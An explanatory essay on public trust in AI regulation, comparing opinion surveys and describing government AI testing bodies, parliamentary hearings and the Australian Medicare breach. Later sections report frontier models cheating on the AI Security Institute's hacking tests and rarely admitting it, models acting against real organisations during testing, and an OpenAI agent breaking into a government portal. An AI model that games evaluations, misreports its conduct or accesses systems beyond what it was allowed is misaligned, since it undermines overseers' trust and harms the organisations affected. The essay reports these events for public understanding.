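| Italy | 50% | 37% |
| Indonesia | 76% | 74% |
| United States | 31% | 44% |
| Britain | 39% | 57% |
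| Germany | 49% | 70% |
| Canada | 40% | 64% |
| India | 65% | 89% |

Argentines are much more trusting than Germans in one survey and much less trusting in the other. Across all 21 countries, the correlation between the two surveys' figures is only about 0.3, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Without India and Indonesia, which scored high in both, it is roughly zero.

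Nations are hard to rank by trust because the Ipsos and Pew surveys order them differently. In the Ipsos survey, Americans trusted their government on AI less than any other public did, a finding often repeated as a general fact. In Pew's survey, Greeks, Argentines, Brazilians, Italians and the Japanese all trusted their own countries less than Americans trusted theirs. It is safer to conclude from both surveys that American trust is below average and Indonesian trust is high.

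### A choice between safety and innovation

Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random. Unlike questions about trust, these choices can require people to give something up. In December 2025, the survey company Dynata recruited 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country.

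Each person saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI: three pairs about the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. Before each set, a short text described the benefits and risks of AI in that area. The proposals differed in up to three ways:

- The purpose was to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI".
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules.
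- The rules would apply at either the national or the international level.

People chose one proposal from each pair and also rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support).

Lundgren and Tallberg's main measure is the marginal mean, the average result for all the proposals that share a feature:

MM(*l*) = E[*Y* | *X* = *l*]

Here *X* is one of the three features, *l* is the version of it that a proposal had, and *Y* is 1 if the person chose the proposal and 0 if not. People chose one proposal from each pair, so each version of a feature that nobody cared about would score 50%. Safety scored about 56% and innovation about 44%, a gap of 12 points. The preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were much weaker, at about 3 points each.

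The 12-point gap understates how often people picked safety when they had to choose between safety and innovation. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so those choices couldn't show which purpose people preferred. If *p* is the share of choices that went to safety in the other 57% of pairs, then 0.57 × (2*p* − 1) should equal the gap, which was 0.125 before rounding. That makes *p* about 61%, a clear majority for safety, with roughly four in ten choices going to innovation.

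When the three preferences are combined, Lundgren and Tallberg's model implies that people would choose a proposal for international safety rules made by governments about 59% of the time. They would choose national rules made by companies to promote innovation, which Lundgren and Tallberg think resembles current American policy, about 41% of the time. Even the less popular features received average ratings above the midpoint of the scale, so people generally preferred some regulation to none.

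The countries differed more about who should make the rules than about safety. The first column of figures shows average agreement with the statement "AI requires regulation" on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | AI requires regulation | Safety or innovation | Government or firms | National or international |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | 5.59 | Safety, but not significant | Government | National |
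| Germany | 5.30 | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| India | 4.77 | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Safety, strongly | Government | No clear preference |

China is the main exception on safety. If Chinese people had no preference, a gap at least as big as the one in the survey would still turn up about 7% of the time (*p* = 0.072), above the usual 5% cutoff. The result became significant when Lundgren and Tallberg left out the survey weights, which adjust for groups that the sample under-represents. They describe the Indian result in the same way in their supplementary analysis. A weak preference for safety in both countries is more plausible than none.

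Trust in government did not predict whether people thought AI needed regulating. On the seven-point scale, people with high trust scored only 0.12 higher than otherwise similar people with low trust, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. People who saw AI as a high risk scored 0.63 higher than those who saw it as a low risk. Lundgren and Tallberg hadn't planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than their main results.

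This seems to conflict with the American survey by Bullock and colleagues, in which people who trusted government more were more willing to slow AI or ban its most advanced forms. The wording of the questions may explain the difference, since only a government can enforce a ban, but "AI requires regulation" doesn't specify who would regulate. Distrust could also push people either way, because someone who thinks AI companies control her government may want strict rules for that reason. In another unplanned analysis, where the question did mention governments, people who trusted their government more also preferred it more strongly to technology firms.

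Lundgren and Tallberg also compared people who had high incomes, a good education and professional or managerial jobs with people who had none of these. The preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker in the first group. Most officials who write justifications for AI policy probably belong to that group, and they may overestimate how much other people care about innovation.

None of the proposals was about whether a company may release a frontier model. "Safety against AI harms" is also an attractive phrase, and people could choose it without giving up anything they could picture. Ipsos (2026) asked people in 21 countries about a different trade-off in a survey for Google. According to Stanford HAI, 58% thought it more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI, while 41% favoured protecting industries that AI might affect. Among Germans, who strongly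 favoured safety in the experiment, 63% chose the advances.

These results are compatible, because people can want protection from harm without wanting to protect an industry from competition. But officials can cite one survey to claim public support for caution, or the other to claim public support for speed.

### Samples and agreeable answers

Online surveys miss people who are rarely online, and their share of the public varies by country. In the Melbourne survey, Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and highly educated. The survey found that employees in emerging economies used AI the most, but Stanford HAI points out that in data on whole populations, AI use rises with a country's wealth. Still, the Melbourne researchers found that the differences between countries remained after they controlled for age and education.

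Weighting can correct such a sample only if it includes enough people from the underrepresented groups. In the experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg, only 3% of the British respondents and 5% of the Indian ones had little education. With the weights used to correct for this, one Indian respondent could count 62 times as much as another, so the Indian results depend heavily on a few people's answers.

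Many respondents also weren't reading closely. One question looked like it was about news sources, but the text told people to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok". About 61% did so overall, but only 47% in India. People also chose the first proposal 56% of the time.

These faults did little harm to the main result, because careless respondents were as likely to be shown safety first as innovation first. The preferences were slightly stronger among respondents who passed the attention test. But if careless respondents tend to click "agree", they raise a plain percentage, such as the share of Indians who trust their government, and nothing in the survey corrects for it.

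Agreeable answering is a particular problem for comparisons between countries. Some people agree with almost any statement a pollster gives them, whether from politeness or boredom, and they are more common in some countries than in others. Suppose that a share *s* of a country's people always agree, and that a share *t* of the rest really do trust the government. A poll that asks whether people agree will record

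*s* + (1 − *s*) × *t*

Suppose *t* is 50% in two countries, meaning that people with an actual opinion are equally divided in both. If 10% of people always agree in the first country and 40% in the second, measured trust will be 55% in the first and 70% in the second.

Pollsters can detect the tendency to agree with any statement by giving a random half of the sample the opposite statement. If a share *s* of people agree with whichever statement they are given, and everyone else has a definite opinion, the shares who agree with "I trust the government" and "I don't trust the government" will add up to 100% plus *s*. In an invented example where 81% agree with the first and 39% with the second, *s* would be 20%, and real trust among the other 80% would be (81 − 20) ÷ 80, or about 76%.

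Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) reports several results as the share of people who agree with a statement, which can hide how strongly they agree. Of the 79% who agreed that companies should have to disclose their use of AI, only about half agreed strongly.

People's tendency to agree with survey statements might help explain why Argentina, Brazil and Mexico all scored higher with Ipsos than with Pew, although unrepresentative online samples could also have raised their Ipsos scores. That tendency can't explain why Americans scored lower with Ipsos, since it should have raised their score.

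People in different countries also use rating scales differently. Chinese respondents in the experiment rated every kind of proposal higher than others did. Lundgren and Tallberg attribute this to answering habits rather than greater enthusiasm, so they rely mainly on which of two proposals respondents chose, because nobody could choose both.

### What high trust means in China and Singapore

The clearest case of high trust in a government to regulate AI is Singapore, where 81% of respondents to the Ipsos survey expressed such trust. There is no equivalent figure for China. Pew didn't survey either country, and Stanford HAI reports Chinese answers to other Ipsos questions but not to this one. The best evidence on China comes from the seven-country experiment, where Chinese participants had the strongest preference for government over companies.

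The two governments explain their decisions very differently. In 2023 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules for chatbots and similar services, invited comments and issued a milder final version. The rules say that development and security matter equally. They prohibit content that threatens state power, and they require services that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register. The regulator publishes lists of registered services, which show citizens that a chatbot passed but not by how much. This fits Mark and Morison's description of a government that sees AI mainly as a risk to stability.

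Singapore had no general AI law at the time of the Ipsos survey. Its officials mostly issued voluntary guidance, such as a 2024 framework for generative AI, and argued that people and companies would adopt AI more readily if they could trust it. The government also released AI Verify, software that companies can use to test their own systems. Singaporeans who trust their government to regulate AI responsibly may therefore be approving of its light regulation. An American who also favors light regulation might say she doesn't trust her government, because she thinks it is about to regulate too heavily.

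People may report high trust because they really are confident in their government. In the study by Fu, Xu and Zhang, Chinese respondents rated lawful and respectful policies as more legitimate than others. People who were just giving the safe answer would have had little reason to make that distinction.

Singapore's secret-ballot election in May 2025, a month after the Ipsos survey, offers a rough check on the survey's results. The governing party won about 66% of the vote, which is lower than the share of respondents who said they trusted the government to regulate AI. Unless the survey was badly wrong, some opposition voters must also trust the government to do this. That would suggest confidence in the state that goes beyond party loyalty, though respondents' tendency to give agreeable answers could account for part of the difference.

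Economic optimism is another explanation. According to Stanford HAI, more than 80% of people in both countries expect AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years, and both publics are relatively hopeful about its effect on jobs. In China, 78% expect it to save them time, against 56% worldwide. In 19 of Pew's 25 countries, people who were excited about AI had more trust in their country to regulate it. They may trust the regulator because they expect to benefit from AI, or they may be excited because they think the regulator is competent. Either way, they might lose that trust after a serious accident or mass layoffs.

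People may also be afraid to answer frankly. Political scientists test for this with list experiments. They give one random group a list of three harmless statements and ask each person how many are true of them, but not which ones. A second random group gets the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as "I support the Communist Party". Nobody has to reveal their opinion of the party, but the difference between the groups' average counts estimates the share of people who support it. If the averages were 1.90 and 2.55, the estimate would be 65%.

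In China, list experiments produce much lower estimates of support for the regime than direct questions do. Robinson and Tannenberg (2019), in *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states*, ran four list experiments online and found that direct questions overstated support by about 25 percentage points. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, found about 90% support for the Communist Party when they asked directly and between 50% and 70% when they used list experiments.

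List experiments have their own errors. Respondents may lose count when a list is longer, which would make support look lower than it is. Frightened respondents can also add one to their total, which would make support look higher, so Carter and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper limit.

Fear therefore seems to inflate reported support for the Chinese regime considerably, but probably at least half of those surveyed did support it. None of these experiments was about AI, and subtracting 25 points from a poll on chatbots would be a guess, since people may feel freer to criticise a technical regulator than the party. Fear may also explain the Chinese preference for government over technology firms, because "government authorities" was the safe answer.

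Even sincere trust is hard to interpret where the state controls the news. Someone who never hears about a regulator's mistakes can believe that it makes none. Her trust would be weak evidence of whether she would accept the regulator's reasons after hearing a good argument against them.

In Singapore, optimism and confidence in the state look like better explanations than fear, though the survey can't show how much each contributes. In China, all three probably matter.

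### Measuring acceptance itself

None of these surveys measures whether people accept a particular justification. Pew and Ipsos measured trust in a regulator, and Lundgren and Tallberg measured which policies people prefer. OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* studies attitudes to governments' own use of AI. Ilse's acceptance depended on one point, stolen copies of the model, which a yes or no to the Ipsos question would not have recorded.

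A survey of acceptance would need an actual decision and the reasons for it. Researchers could tell everyone in the sample that their government has allowed the release of a new model, and give a random half the official reasons as well. Everyone would then answer two questions:

- Would you have made the same decision?
- Are you willing to go along with it?

The first question measures support. If more people are willing to go along with the decision after reading the reasons, the increase is the effect of the justification. Those who read the reasons would also say which of the justification's five claims they believed, so the government could see which ones people rejected.

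Researchers could separate acceptance from resignation by asking people who would go along with the decision whether they would object if objecting could reverse it. Those who would object are resigned. As in the test of Jasanoff's account, other random groups should read about a decision to block the model.

Such a survey would have to be large. Suppose that about half the people in a country would go along with the decision anyway, and that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a justification that raises this by 5 percentage points, with the usual 5% limit on false alarms. The number of people needed in each group is

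*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,570

or about 3,100 people in the country. Detecting a 5-point difference between two countries in how much the justification helps would take twice as many in each group, so about 6,300 people per country. Lundgren and Tallberg had about 2,000 per country, which was enough for their purposes because each person made nine choices. In China researchers should also use a list experiment to ask whether people go along with the decision, which would require a larger sample still.

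## How government testing and expert reports reach the public

Before people can judge a government's reasons for a decision about a frontier model, someone has to test the model and publish the results. Several governments now have a state evaluation body, an office that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Britain's is the AI Security Institute, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview for hacking ability and published its findings.

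### One test, from access to headline

The technology news site The Decoder reported that Anthropic had limited its Mythos Preview model to about 50 companies. The institute got early access, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, and could compare the model with older ones because it had run similar tests since 2023.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. No model could do this at expert level before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. The second is a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next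 best model.

The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once given access to the network. It noted that the practice networks had no defenders and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the tests may overstate the danger to a well-run network. It also noted that the testers had limited how much computing the model could use and expected it to do better with more, so the tests may understate its abilities.

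The institute published the scores, the number of attempts and the computing limit, but no usable details of the attacks. It didn't explain what terms Anthropic had set, whether the company had seen the text in advance, who had reviewed the results or whether any were missing. The answers may all be innocent, but readers have no way to find out.

News outlets could report the same evaluation differently. The institute had called the model a "step up" in a field already improving quickly. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* found the picture "more nuanced" than the hype and cited the apprentice-level tasks, of which the model completed more than 85%. But easy tasks don't distinguish well between strong models, and most of the new information came from the harder ones.

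A month later the institute tested a newer version of Mythos, which finished the company network simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to finish a simulated attack on an industrial site, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Shah (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that Mythos "appears to have gained new capabilities". A reader could conclude from this that the same model had taught itself more, but Anthropic had supplied a different version.

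The rise from 3 to 6 is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the two versions were equally able and each attempt was independent, a gap at least that large would occur about 37% of the time. The industrial simulation is better evidence of progress. The institute warned in April that the first version's failure there didn't show it was bad at such attacks, because it got stuck on an ordinary office network along the way. Anyone reassured by that failure would have had reason to reconsider about a month later.

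Ilse could use the April report at her hospital, because she knows whether its network is weakly defended and the institute advised organisations to install updates promptly, restrict access and keep logs. But the institute wrote that it "cannot say for sure" whether the model would defeat good defences, and Ilse couldn't repeat the test herself.

### Headlines about cheating

In July the institute reported that models break the rules of its tests. It had run five models from OpenAI and Anthropic 475 times each on hacking tasks. The sweeping headline of Constantin's (2026) news article, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, closely matched what the institute itself had written: "Every model we have tested for this behaviour attempted to cheat."

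The Decoder's headline, *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, is accurate but leaves out how often this happened. The article gives the rates further down, from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, and about 11% across all 2,375 runs. The institute treats these figures as minimums because its monitoring may have missed some cases. It also cautioned that "cheating" needn't imply an intention to deceive, a qualification that is hard to fit in a headline.

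A smaller change of wording altered the meaning more. When the testers asked the models about their cheating, the models admitted to it and called it wrong less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Constantin wrote that most of the models wouldn't admit it. But the institute was counting answers, not models, and the same model might admit to cheating in 40% of its answers and not in the rest.

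The story had changed further by the time it appeared in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, which took it from the British tabloid The Sun. The headline, *Modelele AI au încercat să păcălească sistemele de securitate*, says the models tried to fool "security systems", and the article gives one of them the wrong version number. It also quotes the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, calling AI a "clear and present danger" to global security, so a finding about how far to trust test scores had become part of an argument about national defence.

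In August, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that models had acted against real people and organisations during the institute's own tests. The institute therefore has to report on its own safety as well as the models', and the public has no other source for this information.

### Who can compel, publish or refuse

The institute's American counterpart, until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* gives its yearly budget as $10 million, about an eighth of the British institute's. A director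 hired in April lost the job within days. His successor left after a few months, and the head of NIST has run the centre since.

In June 2026, officials told the centre to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the president's executive order on AI, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The Commerce Department also took down a page about its testing agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* cautions that the removal doesn't necessarily mean the programme has ended.

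Members of Congress from both parties objected after CAISI stopped publishing its research. Republican Senator Ted Budd argued that open findings help American developers and researchers (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Democratic Congressman Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Department to justify the removed page, the blocked reports and the departure of two directors, who he understood had been ousted by the White House. Associated Press reported in November that CAISI had still not resumed publishing its research.

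The centre does still publish on methods. On 24 November it asked for comments on a draft guide, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the help a model gives people beyond what they could manage without it. Scale AI, a private partner, has also published results. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 chemistry questions with possible harmful uses, which the company developed with the centre and tried on about 30 models. Americans learned from the company's announcement that the models were generally right about half the time, and often answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous.

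The centre no longer controls publication of the most consequential American tests. The June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), puts the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of deciding which models pass the classified threshold for hacking ability. Officials are to share the assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", but the order doesn't mention the public. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House announced the framework without disclosing the measures it would use or a starting date.

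The EU has the strongest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, require access to a model to run its own evaluation, and order the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn from the European market. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to dangers it has missed.

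A company doesn't need the European Commission's approval before it releases a model, so the Commission would often be restricting a model that people already use. Citizens may also see little of its reasoning. The EU AI Act requires a public list of the models that pose systemic risk, but it also requires officials to protect trade secrets. The Commission's powers are too new for anyone to know how it will balance the two.

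The International AI Safety Report works differently from all three offices. Governments agreed to it at a summit in Britain in November 2023. It reviews published research, with contributions from about 100 experts, and is chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Countries and international organisations nominate a panel of advisers, but the writers decide what goes in. This gives them more freedom than the UN's climate panel, where governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. It also lets a government back the report without committing itself to any of its claims.

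The report contains no tests of its own and no policy recommendations. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, two months before Mythos Preview, with shorter updates in between. Citizens can use it to learn where scientists agree about AI in general, but it is little help in judging a minister's claim about a model released last week.

| | British institute | American centre | EU AI Office | International AI Safety Report |
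|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Science ministry | Commerce Department, with White House intervention | European Commission | Britain chose the chair; governments nominate advisers |
| Who pays | British government, roughly $80 million a year | US government, $10 million a year | EU budget | Britain supplies the secretariat |
| What it can compel | Nothing | Nothing | Documents, access and changes to a model | Nothing |
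| What it publishes | Test results, research and trends | Methods, but no longer its model reports | Guidance and a list of systemic-risk models | A long review of research, with updates |
| Whether it can say no | No | No | Yes, through the Commission | No |

The US government can still refuse by another route, as it did with the export controls on Fable 5, but the Commerce Department's own testing centre published no finding to support those controls.

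### Access by permission

The British and American offices can't compel companies to submit models, so the companies decide which closed models the offices see. This can distort the public record even if every test is done honestly. Suppose companies build 20 models in a year, 6 of them dangerous, and submit all 14 safe ones but only 2 of the dangerous ones. The testers will truthfully report that 2 of the 16 models they tested, or 12.5%, were dangerous, when the real share is 30%.

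This can happen without any company lying. A company might decline a test because its staff are busy or because the model is for internal use only. A testing office could reduce the problem by publishing which models it asked to test and how the companies answered. This would not weaken security, though the office might lose some of the companies' goodwill.

Anyone can download and test open-weight models, unlike closed ones. The AI Security Institute found that the recent open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Testers therefore have a strong reason to want early access to closed models, because it may show them what anyone will be able to download half a year later.

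It also means that Western governments can most easily publish bad news about Chinese models, since many of the leading ones are open. Budd praises the American centre for exposing security flaws in DeepSeek's models. Khanna quotes a joint American and British finding that the safeguards of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, don't stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Both findings may be right, but a citizen who heard only these wouldn't know how American models compare.

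### Developers' reports as official evidence

When a minister says that officials have examined a model, she could mean that they tested it themselves, checked the developer's tests, or read the developer's report. These are very different kinds of evidence, but the public usually hears them described in the same words.

The EU relies heavily on developers' own reports. Under a 2025 code of practice, companies that sign it assess their own models and send the AI Office a report on the risks. They often have to bring in outside evaluators too, but they only have to publish a summary of the report, and only if that helps manage the risk. The Commission's power to demand access matters most here, because a company that knows officials may repeat its tests has a reason to report them accurately. If the Commission rarely uses that power, companies will have less reason to do so.

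The International AI Safety Report has a similar problem that is harder to fix. It draws on published research, which for the newest models often means documents from the company that made them. The scientists who write the report can point out a weak method, but they can't inspect a test the company left out. A company's claim can then reach the public with the backing of a hundred scientists and a few dozen governments, though nobody outside the company has checked it.

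Even the British institute's tests depended on Anthropic to supply the model. The results for Mythos Preview changed within a month because the version changed, so a score applies to a released product only if the company released the version that the institute tested. Testers may also need a version without the safeguards that customers get. Testing that version shows what a thief could do with a stolen copy, but it can overstate what an ordinary customer could do.

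### The case for secrecy and for cooperation

Some secrecy is justified. A full account of a successful attack would show others how to repeat it. Publishing a test's questions also spoils the test, because developers may train their models on them, deliberately or not. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that a good test must be one the models have never seen. The British cheating report supports his point, since some of the models had looked for the answers online.

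These reasons apply much more to the test questions and attack methods than to the results. The British institute published Mythos Preview's scores without publishing the attack methods, and its colleagues at the National Cyber Security Centre presumably worry about hackers as much as the NSA does. The NSA could reply that its tests may use secret knowledge of weaknesses in real systems, so an enemy could learn something even from a score. That might justify withholding some scores, but it doesn't explain why the White House withheld a framework for voluntary cooperation with companies.

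Outsiders can also check secret work without publishing it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so nobody can catch its mistakes. It proposes that research centres with security clearance and no funding from developers assess the standard, while the agencies keep the final decision. Citizens still couldn't check the work themselves, but they would no longer have to rely only on the office that made the judgement.

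There is also a good case for cooperating with companies. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* describes how the British institute shares its findings with developers so that they can strengthen a model's safeguards before a wider release. Fixing a flaw in time helps the public more than reporting it later. Britain would also struggle to force an American company to hand over an unreleased model, so an institute that insisted on legal powers might get less access.

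The public can't see cooperation working. If the institute persuades a company to fix a serious flaw and neither mentions it, citizens have no more reason to trust the institute than if it had found nothing. Announcing the repair some months later, without the details, would be a reasonable compromise. By contrast, the Associated Press points out that American officials crash-test cars themselves, publish the data and set national standards, and carmakers must accept this.

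### Advice without a decision

The institute's finding about Mythos Preview covered what could go wrong and, in part, how likely it was, but not how much risk is tolerable or who should decide. In practice, Anthropic decided by limiting the release, and no British official had to approve or refuse anything. A company can still truthfully announce that the institute tested its model, and some people will take this to mean that the government approved it.

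Ministers can also quote advice selectively, as they did with the Southwood committee's report on mad cow disease. The British institute publishes under its own name, which partly protects it because anyone can compare a minister's summary with the original. The public can't make that comparison when an adviser reports only to the White House or the work is classified. An office with no power to reject a model also never has to risk rejecting one, so its silence is weak evidence that the model is safe.

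A committee to judge whether American companies are keeping their promises about outside audits is due to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

### Whether people know these bodies exist

There is very little evidence that ordinary people have heard of any of these bodies, or that they trust them more than ministers or AI companies. The large surveys by Pew and Ipsos asked about countries and governments rather than these bodies. Pew also asked about the EU, but someone can trust the EU to regulate AI without having heard of the AI Office.

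The limited evidence is not encouraging, because people who can't keep track of an office's name are unlikely to know its record. The British body has been called the AI Security Institute since February 2025, but The Decoder, a publication that specialises in AI, still called it the AI Safety Institute in July 2026. The American centre has had three names in under three years.

Critics often claim that a government is destroying trust in its oversight of AI. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, makes this claim in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), blaming weakened agencies, contradictory policy and outside influence. These may be good reasons to distrust the government, but they don't show how many people do, or whether those people distinguish government testers from the White House.

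British pollsters have long found that people trust scientists to tell the truth far more than they trust ministers. The AI Security Institute's staff are scientists who work for a ministry, and nobody seems to have measured whether the public trusts them more like scientists or more like ministers.

An inexpensive survey could show how many people have heard of the institute, provided it corrected for those who claim to have heard of everything. Researchers would ask about the real institute and an invented one. Suppose 30% said they had heard of the real institute and 18% said the same of the invented one. If people who knew the real institute were as likely as everyone else to claim they had heard of the invented one, true awareness would be (30 − 18) ÷ (100 − 18), or about 15%. To measure trust, researchers could show everyone the same finding about a model and vary only whether it was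 attributed to the institute, a minister, the developer or Bengio's panel.

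## Hearings, consultations and citizens' assemblies

Someone who doubts an official finding about a frontier model usually can't question the people who produced it, but members of parliament can do so at a hearing. Governments also invite written comments on their plans, and a few have asked ordinary people to study AI and advise on it. These routes differ in who can ask questions and whether anyone has to reply.

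| | Parliamentary hearing | Written consultation | Citizens' assembly or jury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Politicians and the witnesses they call | Anyone who hears about it and writes in | A small group chosen by lot |
| What they can demand | Answers and documents from people within the country's legal reach | Nothing | Explanations from the experts they meet |
| What government must answer | In principle, the committee's questions and its final report | Usually nothing | Nothing, unless it has promised to |
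| How everyone else finds out | Broadcasts, transcripts and news | Published comments and an official summary | A report, if the press covers it |

### The Medicare hearing

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. OpenAI's security staff had recorded the breach by 12 August, and on 10 September they reported it to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, by emailing an address meant for tips from the public. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met the deputy prime minister on 1 September, and the breach hadn't come up, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*,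 which relays reporting by Guardian Australia.

After an OpenAI agent accessed a government portal, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public in late September that there was no evidence so far that it had reached personal information, as Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal* reports.

Parliament already had a committee that could ask about this. It had set the committee up on 20 August, while OpenAI was still keeping the breach secret, and given it a broad mandate covering the economic, legal, security and social effects of AI. The 12 members came from the governing Labor Party, the Opposition and the independents. In *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026) claim the idea for the Opposition and welcome the government's support.

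The committee questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Altman declined to appear, and an Australian committee can't enforce a summons in California. OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who began by apologising. His apology made headlines, but SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) had reported the company's first apology a week earlier.

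The answers to questions were more useful. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Albanese's assurance that there was "no evidence" of access to personal data is less comforting because the agency hadn't noticed the break-in for nearly three months and first heard of it from the company responsible.

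One member asked why OpenAI hadn't gone straight to ministers. Kwon said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and contacted their technical counterparts, as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports. He also said they had wanted more facts first. OpenAI and Anthropic, which testified the same day, said they would welcome a duty to report such incidents. They conceded that reporting was voluntary at the time, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*.

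Aaron Violi, the Opposition's technology spokesman, asked whether OpenAI had used AI to write the email. Kwon didn't think so but promised to check. A few days later Guardian Australia reported that AI had generated parts of it, including some of the wording, and that employees had checked the final version. This small example shows how a hearing can make a witness commit to an answer that a reporter can then test.

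Almost all of this was about the conduct of OpenAI, which politicians criticised for being slow to tell people about the breach. The government's own conduct came out seven weeks later, through another parliamentary route. Senator Fatima Payman asked for the official correspondence, and on 23 November a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. According to Information Age, they show that OpenAI's email went unnoticed for almost 36 hours, and that another week passed before the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach. Government staff had also worried that OpenAI would announce it before they were ready.

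### What stayed closed

The government had also ordered a "rapid review" by its own departments. On 10 November it published and accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but withheld its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Albanese promised a new AI safety regulator with the power to impose large penalties, under a law he plans to introduce in 2027. The recommendations are more tentative than the announcement. They call for officials to consider reporting rules but create no duty to report anything yet, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

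Australians therefore learned what the government would do next, but not what its investigators thought had gone wrong. Albanese called the incident "minor" in privacy terms, and nobody outside government can check that judgement against the review. When a reporter asked whether the breach would have broken the proposed laws, he did not answer directly.

Officials have decent reasons to keep some of the review secret, since it presumably describes weaknesses in government computers. But they could have published the rest, much as the British institute published Mythos Preview's scores without the attack methods.

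The legal position is also unclear. The federal police told the inquiry in a written answer that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports this, but also says that the agent broke no current law, which the lack of a formal report doesn't establish.

British MPs heard a similar first assurance in November, after a cyberattack locked benefit claimants out of online government services. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told them that AI had enabled the attack and that there was no evidence at that point of stolen personal data, according to ASPI's *Anthropic cracks quantum-safe maths — in theory* (2026). The qualification matters because evidence could still emerge later, and MPs are among the few people who can make a prime minister revisit such an assurance.

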